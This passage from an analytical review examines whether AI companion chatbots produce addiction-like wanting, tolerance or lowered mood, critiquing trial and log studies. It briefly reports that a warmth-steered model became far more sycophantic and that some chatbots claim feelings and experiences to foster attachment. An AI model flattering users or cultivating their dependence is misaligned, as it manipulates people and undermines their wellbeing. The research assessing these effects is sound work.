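*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether repeated chatbot use changes people. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers tracked how much participants liked the chatbot separately from how much they seemed to want it, so this is one of the few studies that bear directly on the addiction models.

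### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to create versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they invited a personal bond. Each layer of a model like this represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can push the model's replies in a particular direction by adding another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's own.

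The researchers trained their vector on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They then created five chatbots by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama. At 1 it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had its own experiences and took a personal interest in the user.

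Users can undo written instructions that tell a chatbot to be more or less friendly, though such instructions would have been simpler to use. In simulated conversations, user requests for a less friendly style lowered the scores of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The same kind of request changed the scores of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. Ordinary Llama was as easy to redirect as the instructed models, so Kirk and colleagues mainly compare the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

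Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of settings. Given Cheng and colleagues' results, flattery could account for some of the trial's reported effects of relationship-seeking.

### Who took part and what they rated

The month-long trial started with 2,028 people, the same sample that the AI Security Institute surveyed about using AI for company. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes a day, on up to 20 days.

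The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five chatbots. They also randomised the subject of the conversations. Some people chose from 25 personal topics in areas such as health, work and relationships, while others debated UK policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for each proposal. Finally, the researchers randomised whether the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations or started afresh each day.

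Another 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same online panel, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single session or a month of sessions. Differences between the two studies are therefore weaker evidence than differences between chatbots within the same study.

After every conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues use the likeability and engagement ratings to measure liking. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers call this sadness "separation distress" and use it as their main measure of wanting. At the start and end of the month, they asked participants about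 loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and about how likely they were to seek company or emotional support from AI in future.

### Less enjoyment and more sadness

The table compares relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in points on the 100-point scales. Where people answered more than once, the differences are averaged over the month.

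| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking models | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +5.4 | The difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Likeability | +7.4 | The difference shrank |
| Helpfulness | +0.2, within the margin of error | The difference stayed about the same |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose with all models, and faster with relationship-seeking ones |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell with all models, and faster with relationship-seeking ones |
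| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.9 | The benefit declined with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

The relationship-seeking models lost some of their lead in engagingness over the relationship-avoiding models, but falling enjoyment explains only about half of that change. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points between the first session and the twentieth, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by almost 4 points. People still found the relationship-seeking models more engaging at the end.

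Conversations about personal topics followed a similar course. At first, people found them nearly 3 points more engaging than debates about policy, but the difference was not significant when averaged over the month. People also came to find them less helpful. Memory had no effect on how much people liked their chatbot, although most people whose chatbot had memory noticed that it remembered them.

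Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships as attachment deepens. They find it more worrying that distress rose while people felt less understood, because people usually feel better understood as a friendship grows. Still, users of relationship-seeking models felt much better understood than other users throughout the month, so the decline started from a higher level.

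People who had used relationship-seeking models were more likely to say they would seek company from AI in future, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers. Discussing personal topics had a slightly larger effect, of 7.4 points. Neither effect appeared a month after a single session, which suggests that one conversation is not enough to change people's intentions.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the Institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes people as seeking more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A summary of the talk calls this pattern "addiction-like". But the trial measured what people expected to do, and people don't always do what they expect. Nobody recorded whether they sought out a companion afterwards.

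### Saying goodbye, and health after a month

The one piece of behavioural evidence came at the end of the last session, when the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took a little extra time and didn't change their pay. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. Those who did had an average separation distress of 66, compared with 36 for those who left immediately.

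People may say goodbye to a chatbot after a month for many reasons, including politeness and curiosity. Users of the coldest chatbot also said goodbye fairly often, so goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. Kirk and colleagues suspect these users wanted to see how such an impersonal system would respond. Nearly 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of people with the other chatbots.

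None of this noticeably changed people's emotional or social health, each of which the researchers measured by combining several questions into one score. Compared with relationship-avoiding models, relationship-seeking models changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.06. They changed social health by 0.05 standard deviations, which was also within the margin of error.

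The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group's emotional health was 0.16 standard deviations better, and the personal group's was about the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit they could have got elsewhere, without directly harming them. It isn't clear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, and this comparison relies on two groups that the researchers did not randomise.

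The trial had larger effects on how people saw AI. Participants placed relationship-seeking models 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average user still saw the chatbot as more of a tool. People who had used these models for a month also rated AI in general 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed and 5 points higher on whether it really was conscious.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

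Liking, separation distress, feeling understood and intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around 0.5, and were lower at the warmest setting. An earlier test with 297 people found that the warmest setting hardly reduced the coherence of the chatbot's replies, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. For example, a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may remind users that it never had one.

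The researchers describe the vector's setting as a dose, and note that larger doses of drugs usually produce more dependence. They see the weaker response to the warmest chatbot as a sign that people have some defences against it. But a drug user's dose is how much they take, while the setting controls what the chatbot is like, so it is closer to the amount of sugar in a drink. People may prefer a moderately sweet drink to a very sweet one and still drink too much of it. In the earlier calculation, the weaker response would mean that the effect per unit, A, is highest at moderate warmth. It doesn't show what happens when someone spends more hours with the chatbot they like best.

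The peak matters more for how companies design chatbots. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 rate how relationship-seeking the replies were. The ratings rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.27, between ordinary Llama and the setting with the strongest effects.

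A company that chose its model from users' first impressions would tend to end up near that peak, because relationship-seeking models have their greatest advantage in the first conversation. This could happen without anyone intending to make users attached. But the ratings cover single replies from the models themselves, and the companies may add instructions that make their apps warmer or colder. The ratings also stop in 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

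### The people who liked it less and wanted it more

Average liking could fall while average separation distress rises, even if no single user experiences both changes. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month, and sorted people into four profiles.

| Profile | Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
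| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 44.8% |
| Decoupled dependency | Down | Up | 23.4% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 19.1% |
| Decoupled satiation | Up | Down | 12.7% |

Nearly a quarter of participants fell into the dependency profile, but this is not good evidence that they were becoming dependent, because the share is lower than we would expect if changes in liking and separation distress were unrelated. Adding up the rows shows that separation distress rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 42.5%, which would put 0.682 × 0.425, or 29%, in the profile. People whose liking fell were therefore less likely than others to become sadder about the conversations ending, which is the opposite of what the name "decoupled dependency" suggests.

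Random variation alone could also put people in this profile. People's ratings go up and down from day to day, depending on the topic or how tired they are. Even if nobody's liking really changed, about half of the participants would appear to like the chatbot slightly less over time, because the profiles have no minimum size for a decline. If separation distress rose in 68% of people, independently of any change in liking, about 34% would end up in the dependency profile.

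The researchers' method for estimating each person's trend adds to the problem. It moves uncertain estimates towards the average, which is a sensible way to reduce noise. But average separation distress was rising, so the method would assign a slight rise to someone whose answers hadn't changed. That person would then count as wanting the chatbot more.

### One extra case for every 20 people

Comparing chatbots avoids much of this, because random variation should affect all of them about equally. Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of having the dependency profile were 1.32 times as high with relationship-seeking models as with relationship-avoiding ones. They convert this into a "number needed to harm", the number of people who would have to use a relationship-seeking model for one more person to have the profile.

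Converting the odds ratio of 1.32 to percentage points requires knowing how common the profile is without relationship-seeking. The published figures imply a share of about 21%, which is odds of 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of 0.351, which is a share of 0.351/1.351, or 26%. That is an increase of 5 percentage points, or one extra case for every 20 people.

By the same method, personal topics produced one extra case for every 28 people compared with policy debates. Combining personal topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case for every 12 people compared with having neither, which implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%. This combination is the most like real AI companions.

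The researchers tested only for increases here, which makes it easier to get a significant result. If they had also tested for decreases, the result for personal topics would not have been significant by the usual standard. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

Average liking fell with relationship-seeking models and rose with relationship-avoiding ones, so a difference between the groups was likely even if everyone responded in much the same way. More users of relationship-seeking models would have falling ratings, and the extra cases don't have to come from a vulnerable minority. "Harm" is also a strong word for these cases, since someone could have this profile because they enjoyed the chatbot two points less and were three points sadder when it ended.

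### Is sadness at an ending a kind of wanting?

Being sad that something has ended is different from wanting, which in incentive-sensitisation theory means a pull triggered by cues. People can be sad when a television series ends, even if the last season was the weakest, without feeling any urge to watch it again.

Sadness of this kind could just as easily be a sign of attachment. A Harvard D3 article about Julian De Freitas's work lists separation distress as one of four markers of an attachment relationship, along with wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. Kirk and colleagues describe separation distress as their core measure of attachment, and then use it as their measure of wanting.

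That doesn't establish that the participants were attached in the full sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that these bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies show neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

The timing of the rise is another reason for doubt. Separation distress increased mainly in the fourth week, when participants were about to lose access for good. On the first three Fridays, they only had to wait until Monday for another conversation. They rated the same statement each week, but by the end it described a much bigger loss.

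This also affects the individual profiles, because each person rated their sadness only four times. Suppose someone answered 30 in each of the first three weeks and 40 in the last. A straight line fitted to those answers rises by 3 points a week, so this person would seem to want the chatbot more each week, even though their answers changed only in the last. Some participants may also have been sorry to lose an easy source of income. That could have contributed to the rise across all the chatbots, but it wouldn't explain why relationship-seeking models produced more sadness.

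The researchers could have separated the effects of repeated use and losing access by ending the conversations after one week for some people and four weeks for others. If the four-week group were sadder at the end, repeated use would be the likely cause. There is some support for an effect of repeated use, because people were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after one session, and the chatbot's warmth made a difference only after a month.

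One of the weekly statements was closer to wanting. Participants rated whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between daily sessions. Kirk and colleagues combined these answers with whether participants had used the chatbot's information or advice, and called the result reliance. Relationship-seeking models raised reliance by 2.7 points, less than half as much as they raised separation distress. The subject of the conversations made a larger difference. In the first week, reliance was 7 points higher for people discussing personal topics than for people debating policy, and by the fourth week it was 10 points higher. The widening gap might reflect a growing desire for the chatbot, but it could also mean that people with personal problems found more uses for its advice.

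### How the two models do

The trial comes closer than any survey to properly testing the addiction models, because neither the chatbot nor the length of the conversations changed much over the month. But participants used the chatbot so little that some of the models' predictions were unlikely to come true.

| Prediction | Result | Allostatic model | Incentive-sensitisation theory |
|---|---|---|---|
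| A fixed amount becomes less enjoyable | Small fall with relationship-seeking models | Passes, weakly | Allows this but doesn't require it |
| Wanting grows faster than liking | Sadness and intentions moved this way | Can also explain this | Passes only if these count as wanting |
| Emotional baseline falls | No overall effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health | Fails at this level of use | Doesn't require a fall |
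| People choose to use more | Sessions had a fixed schedule | Untested | Untested |
| Cues trigger urges | Not measured | Untested | Untested |
| Craving persists or returns after a break | No follow-up after the month of conversations | Untested | Untested |
| A minority is much more vulnerable | No group reacted unusually strongly to companion features | Not supported | Not supported |

The fall in enjoyment could be either tolerance or boredom. In the allostatic model, tolerance comes with low mood between sessions, but people can get bored of a chatbot without that low mood. Boredom is the simpler explanation because relationship-seeking models did not worsen emotional health.

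That is only weak evidence against the allostatic model, though. Twenty ten-minute conversations come to 3 hours and 20 minutes over the month, or slightly more with a few extra weekly tasks. Participants had nearly 24 hours to recover after most sessions, and a weekend after every fifth, so they were more like the rats with one hour of cocaine a day than those with six hours, which escalated their intake. Some users on the Character.AI forum described spending far more time with their chatbots.

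Participants also had no way to escalate their use. They couldn't earn more by having a second conversation with the study's chatbot, and they had a financial reason to turn up for the next one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that unpaid users might behave differently, so the low dropout rate is weak evidence that participants wanted to return.

People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and a 20-point higher intention to seek AI companionship. People with poorer social health, which included loneliness, found the chatbots less engaging than other participants did, yet were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This could be wanting without liking, but loneliness could also explain it, because social health was measured before the trial and lonely people have reason to look for company even if they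 don't expect to enjoy it much.

Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether any group responded more strongly to the combination of a relationship-seeking chatbot and personal topics. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The vulnerable groups reacted more to chatbots of every kind, including cold ones that discussed policy. The tests could still have missed a very small minority who reacted differently.

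People's mood ratings from immediately before conversations may be the most useful measurement for the allostatic model, though they received little attention. The researchers recorded mood before and after conversations, and used the earlier rating to work out how much each conversation had improved it. If the earlier ratings fell steadily only among people with relationship-seeking models, that would be early evidence of a lowered emotional baseline.

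## Whether use escalates

Both addiction models predict that some people will choose to use a chatbot more and more. The month-long trial couldn't test this because it set how often people talked and for how long. To test it, researchers first have to decide what to count, and then they need records of people who can chat as much as they like.

### What is a dose of conversation?

Researchers can weigh a dose of cocaine, but they could measure a dose of conversation by the minutes someone spends, the number of sessions, the emotional intensity of a session, its intimacy (how much the user reveals about themselves) or the number of characters they talk to. These measures can move in opposite directions, as they do for Nadia, an invented user of a companion app.

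| Measure | Nadia's first week | Her twelfth week |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 14 |
| Minutes per session | 40 | 5 |
| Total minutes | 120 | 70 |
| Emotional intensity | High: battles and cliffhangers | Low: quiet chats morning and night |
| Intimacy | Low: she reveals nothing about herself | High: she talks about her divorce |
| Characters | 6 | 1 |

Nadia has cut her minutes by 42%, but she now has more than four times as many sessions. In the allostatic model, the recovery time between sessions is crucial, and hers has shrunk from an average of about 56 hours to 12. But each session is also much shorter, and nobody knows how much a five-minute chat lowers mood afterwards, if at all.

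*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) collected web traffic for 110 platforms. Visits to romantic and sexual companion sites averaged 5 minutes, almost as long as the 6-minute average on sites that combine several kinds of companionship. But people visited the combined sites 16 times a month and the romantic and sexual ones only 3 times, for monthly totals of roughly 96 and 15 minutes. These figures mostly leave out phone apps, where people may behave differently.

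Message length is also a poor measure of escalation. In *PAIR* (2026), a two-week study of a companion chatbot, participants kept starting about as many sessions, but their messages got about 4% shorter each day. Some had learned that they could keep their openings short because the chatbot would ask follow-up questions. Another shared less because its advice had become repetitive. Growing skill and lost interest would therefore look the same in the logs.

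Researchers who study games have also run into this problem. *Generalised Versus Specific Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems* suggests that a gamer's dose includes intensity of play, progress in the game and recognition from other players, as well as time. This broader definition is more realistic, but it makes escalation easier to find, because almost everyone who keeps playing a game will increase at least one of these.

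### More users, or more use?

Total use of chatbots has grown quickly, mainly because more people use them. In the household browsing records used by *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The paper's breakdown implies that the share of households using ChatGPT rose 2.3-fold, while sessions per household using it rose by only about 30%. Even that 30% may not mean that anyone used it more, because households that joined later may have been heavier users from the start.

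*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Across all users, messages per conversation rose by about half. Individuals changed much less, and among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days, conversations became shorter. The overall rise came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Frequent users also differed from other users from the start, so most of them had not gradually become heavy users.

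This is good evidence that chatbots don't generally draw people into ever longer conversations. But Hicke and Tomlinson compared each person's earliest days of Copilot use with their latest, ignoring the gaps between those days. Someone who went from one conversation a week to one a day would show no change. Copilot users also had little interest in company. Small talk was rare, and the most active users did slightly less of it over time.

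### OpenAI's study of heavy users

Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations for OpenAI and MIT. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, and they kept tracking everyone who made the list. After they excluded people who often used languages other than English, about 6,000 remained.

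Phang and colleagues then used automated classifiers to check conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. Even among these heavy users, most people showed most signs rarely or never, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth wasn't necessarily the same people each time.

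They also tracked these users for up to three months. About half the group had at least 14 days of use, and for each of these people they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each sign. Most lines were flat or falling, and a small minority rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rises came from the chatbot or from events in people's lives. With as few as 14 points per line, some would also rise by chance.

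These lines show how emotional people's conversations were, not how much they talked, so a person who doubled every kind of conversation would have a flat line. People also joined the group on an exceptionally busy day, which may have been unusually emotional, so some decline afterwards was likely. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether a minority escalated, but if most heavy users had been turning to ChatGPT for more and more emotional support, more lines would probably have risen.

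Phang and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, completed by 981 people, in which participants agreed to use ChatGPT through a special account for at least five minutes a day and could use it as much as they liked beyond that. Most stayed close to the minimum, while a few used it far more. Among the top tenth of users, the most common combination was an engaging voice with no set task. A month of daily use evidently didn't make most people want much more of it, at least on that account. But Phang and colleagues report each person's total for the month, so it is unclear whether the heaviest users escalated or used it heavily from the first day.

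A few people use chatbots far more than most. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes users who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message that expressed romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. The romance may have kept users talking, or users who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

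### Companion users over weeks and months

Earlier chatbots had trouble holding people's attention. In a 2021 study by Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, people who talked repeatedly to Mitsuku, a chatbot with scripted replies, lost interest as the novelty wore off. Marita Skjuve and colleagues later followed Replika users for twelve weeks. According to the summary in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), the users' conversations came to cover fewer subjects, while their depth changed differently from person to person.

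Users' ratings of a modern chatbot can recover after an early dip. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 110 then talked to a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 once a week, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week. Participants rated it on 22 measures, including how intelligent it seemed and how attached they felt. In the second week, its ratings fell further behind those of their own companions on 16 measures. They began to catch up on most of these from the third week, though this may be because people who disliked the new chatbot had dropped out.

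Hwang and colleagues call one of their measures "tolerance", but the sample item is about feeling an urge to use the companion "more and more", which is closer to wanting. This urge didn't grow during the study. After the first session, participants rated it 0.16 points lower for the new chatbot than for their own companion on a seven-point scale. After the next three sessions, they rated it 0.47, 0.43 and 0.39 points lower. Four sessions is very little exposure, though, and participants couldn't choose to have more.

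A much longer study found no general escalation among people already using a companion app. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using the app. Average daily time fell from 2.69 to 2.24 on a six-step scale, where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60 minutes. People also felt comfortable discussing private matters with slightly fewer chatbots. Heavy users were less likely to take the second survey, which may explain some of the decline.

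But among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described their relationship with them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Like Nadia, the average user may have spent less time with chatbots while coming to see them more as company.

People who used chatbots intensively in Zhang and colleagues' first survey tended to do so in the second, and were also more likely to see them as companions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as engagement reinforcing itself. But the similarity between the surveys shows that people's use stayed in roughly the same order from heaviest to lightest, which would also be true if everyone had halved their use.

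ChatGPT histories provide the clearest evidence that companion-like use has risen. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the complete histories of 300 people and had GPT-4o label each exchange. Before May 2024, about 40% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025, nearly 70% did. On average, the companion-like share of each person's exchanges rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, and these conversations became longer.

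The timing suggests that changes to ChatGPT contributed substantially to the rise, which began when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that made spoken conversation more natural. Companion-like exchanges made up 35% of voice exchanges but only 14% of other exchanges. The share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to feel glad, also rose from 30% to about 60%, while users' tendency to treat it as human stayed roughly level. Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so their data exclude anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon lost interest.

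### Rising use without tolerance

Even when a person's use rises, tolerance is only one of several possible reasons. The most useful way to tell these reasons apart is to ask how the person's enjoyment of a fixed amount of use changes over time.

| Reason for the rise | Enjoyment of a fixed amount | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Falls | A larger amount brings back the old enjoyment |
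| Growing interest | Stays the same or rises | The person finds new things to talk about |
| Habit | Need not change | The person opens the app at the same times each day, without much thought |
| More free time | Stays the same | Use falls again when the person gets busy |
| Better product | Stays the same with the old version | The rise begins with an update |
| Survivorship | Stays the same | The average rises, although no individual uses it more |

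Rising use can look like addiction even when it has another cause. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people often receive emotional support from a chatbot by accident, while using it for something else. If the experience is good, they think better of its support and are more likely to choose it over a person next time. Their use could grow this way for months even if every conversation remained as comforting as the first. This could still be bad for them if they stopped talking to their friends, but their use would have grown because their beliefs about chatbots changed, not because each conversation comforted them less.

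Habits can keep use steady as easily as they can increase it, as the Copilot users show. Daily life also strongly affects use. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 American undergraduates had fewer conversations during spring break, over the summer and around the December holidays, presumably because they used ChatGPT for coursework. Someone who uses a companion to fill empty evenings might use it more during holidays.

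Average use can rise even if no one uses an app more, because light users may be more likely to leave. Suppose an app has 80 users who chat for 10 minutes a day and 20 who chat for an hour, for an average of 20 minutes. If 60 of the light users and 5 of the heavy ones leave within six months, and the rest chat as much as before, the average rises to about 31 minutes. Something like this probably happens in practice, since Zhang and colleagues found that people who had used Character.AI more intensively were more likely to keep using it.

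### The dispute over tolerance in gaming and gambling

Researchers who study gaming and gambling have argued for years about whether tolerance should count as a sign of addiction. DSM-5 includes it in the criteria for both. A gambler meets the criterion if they need to bet more and more money to feel the excitement they want. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* describes tolerance in gaming as needing much more time or intensity to get the same satisfaction.

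A diagnosis of gaming disorder under ICD-11 does not require tolerance, the need to play more to get the same satisfaction. The person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and continue or escalate it despite negative consequences. The pattern must seriously impair their life and normally last at least a year. Someone whose playing time has never increased can therefore have the disorder.

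Critics argue that tolerance is a poor guide even to drug addiction. *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria with suggestions for the future* calls it neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that the developers of one scale of compulsive internet use dropped its tolerance item after finding little evidence of tolerance. In *Evaluating an Internet Gaming Disorder Scale Using Mokken Scaling Analysis*, the tolerance item did not fit with the other symptoms in men's answers. The same paper cites a study in which gamers described in their own words what they wanted more of. They named items, status and progress in the story, and none mentioned needing more time.

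People may also agree with a question about tolerance for reasons other than tolerance. In *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students*, 55.6% of students reported needing to spend increasing amounts of time online to feel satisfied. But in group discussions, students attributed their rising use to easy internet access, such as unlimited data on their phones.

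Those who want to keep tolerance as a criterion reply that it identifies people in trouble. *The Predictive Role of Tolerance and Health Problems in Problem Gambling* found that gamblers who reported tolerance tended to have more symptoms of several kinds later. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* found that among men in treatment for the disorder, tolerance was second only to withdrawal in how closely it was tied to the other symptoms. It didn't rank second among women.

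*Validation of the Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test (IGDT-10)* reports that in a Brazilian survey of 805 gamers, 21 of the 24 people at risk of gaming disorder had signs of tolerance, compared with 6.5% of all the gamers. This also seems to support the criterion, but the comparison is partly circular because tolerance was one of the criteria that put people in the at-risk group. The 6.5% who reported tolerance amounts to 52 people, 31 of whom were not at risk.

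Both sides could be right, because answers to a question can predict problems even if the question doesn't measure tolerance. A gambler who raises his stakes may be trying to win back his losses, and he is likely to have more problems next year whether or not small bets still excite him, so a clinician might reasonably ask the question. To test the allostatic model, though, researchers need to know whether the same amount comes to have a weaker effect.

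### A test of tolerance

A decisive test of whether use escalates would let people use a chatbot freely and track both their use and their enjoyment. Two trials each did half of this. The month-long British trial measured enjoyment but fixed the amount of use, and found that enjoyment fell slightly with relationship-seeking models. The trial by OpenAI and MIT let people use ChatGPT freely and recorded how much they used it.

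Researchers would recruit people who had never used a companion chatbot and give them one that stays the same throughout the study. Everyone would start with a ten-minute conversation and rate how pleasant it was. Half of them, chosen at random, could then use the chatbot as much as they liked for twelve weeks, but would not be paid for using it. The app would log their minutes, sessions and characters. The other half would have only a ten-minute test conversation every two weeks. The unlimited-use group would have the same test conversations, always after a day without the chatbot, so that nobody rated one right after a long session.

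Tolerance would be the likely cause if enjoyment of the ten minutes fell before use rose, and fell mainly in the free-access group. If use rose while enjoyment held steady, growing interest, habit or stronger wanting would be a better explanation. If enjoyment fell but use didn't rise, people might have developed tolerance without trying to make up for it, as in the earlier fixed-dose calculation.

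Boredom could also make the ten minutes less enjoyable. The researchers could check for it by introducing an unfamiliar character in some of the test conversations. Someone who was only bored with the old character should enjoy the new one about as much as they enjoyed their first conversation, while tolerance to chatbot company in general should carry over to the new character.

Researchers could also extend some of the test conversations to half an hour. If people have developed tolerance, the longer conversations should restore some of the lost pleasure. If they don't, minutes are probably the wrong measure of dose.

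The trial would need to be large. If 5% of users escalate, a free-access group of 1,000 would contain only about 50 of them, and the group's average use could stay flat even if theirs rose sharply. The researchers would also have to keep testing people who stopped using the chatbot, or only the most enthusiastic users would be left by the twelfth week.

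## Whether users feel worse between conversations

Unlike incentive-sensitisation theory, the allostatic model requires users' mood between conversations to fall with repeated use. To explain chatbot use, it also requires that conversations bring relief and that the lower mood drives further use. There is good evidence that conversations bring relief, but much less for the other two claims.

### Relief after a conversation

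*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) tests whether chatbots relieve loneliness. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities. The table shows the average scores, with higher scores meaning more loneliness.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
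| Talking to another person online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about 7 points, as did a conversation with a stranger. The change after watching YouTube was within the margin of error. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. The results were similar with those people included.

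Another of their experiments is more useful for testing the allostatic model, because it measured loneliness before every conversation for a week. 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only reported their loneliness. Across the week, the chatbot users' average loneliness was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same, so there was no clear sign of tolerance once the novelty had worn off.

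The published results imply that people's loneliness before chatting fell by a little over a point a day. If each conversation had lowered the baseline, they would have been a little lonelier each day. The control group's loneliness fell by 1.4 points a day, so the chatbot probably didn't cause the improvement. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people in both groups may have found the daily questions caring. But the study lasted only a week, and more people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%).

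### Loneliness after several weeks

The relief from single conversations doesn't seem to produce a lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in the students who texted each other and by about 2% in both other groups. The students who used the chatbot therefore didn't become lonelier, though they improved no more than those who kept a journal.

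A three-week trial of Replika, a commercial companion, also found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, which covers people's satisfaction with their friendships, family relationships and spare time. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day, and compared the 155 who finished.

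After one week and again after two, Replika users felt a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than people who played word games. They averaged about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with just under 1.5 for the word-game players. The difference was gone by the third week, even though the Replika users were still chatting almost every day. An opponent process should grow with repetition, so this looks more like a passing effect of spending time on something social than an early sign of a falling baseline.

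Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 people who had played word games. Many people probably enjoy Wordle more, but if three weeks with Replika had left most users with a low that only Replika could relieve, more of them would have kept using it.

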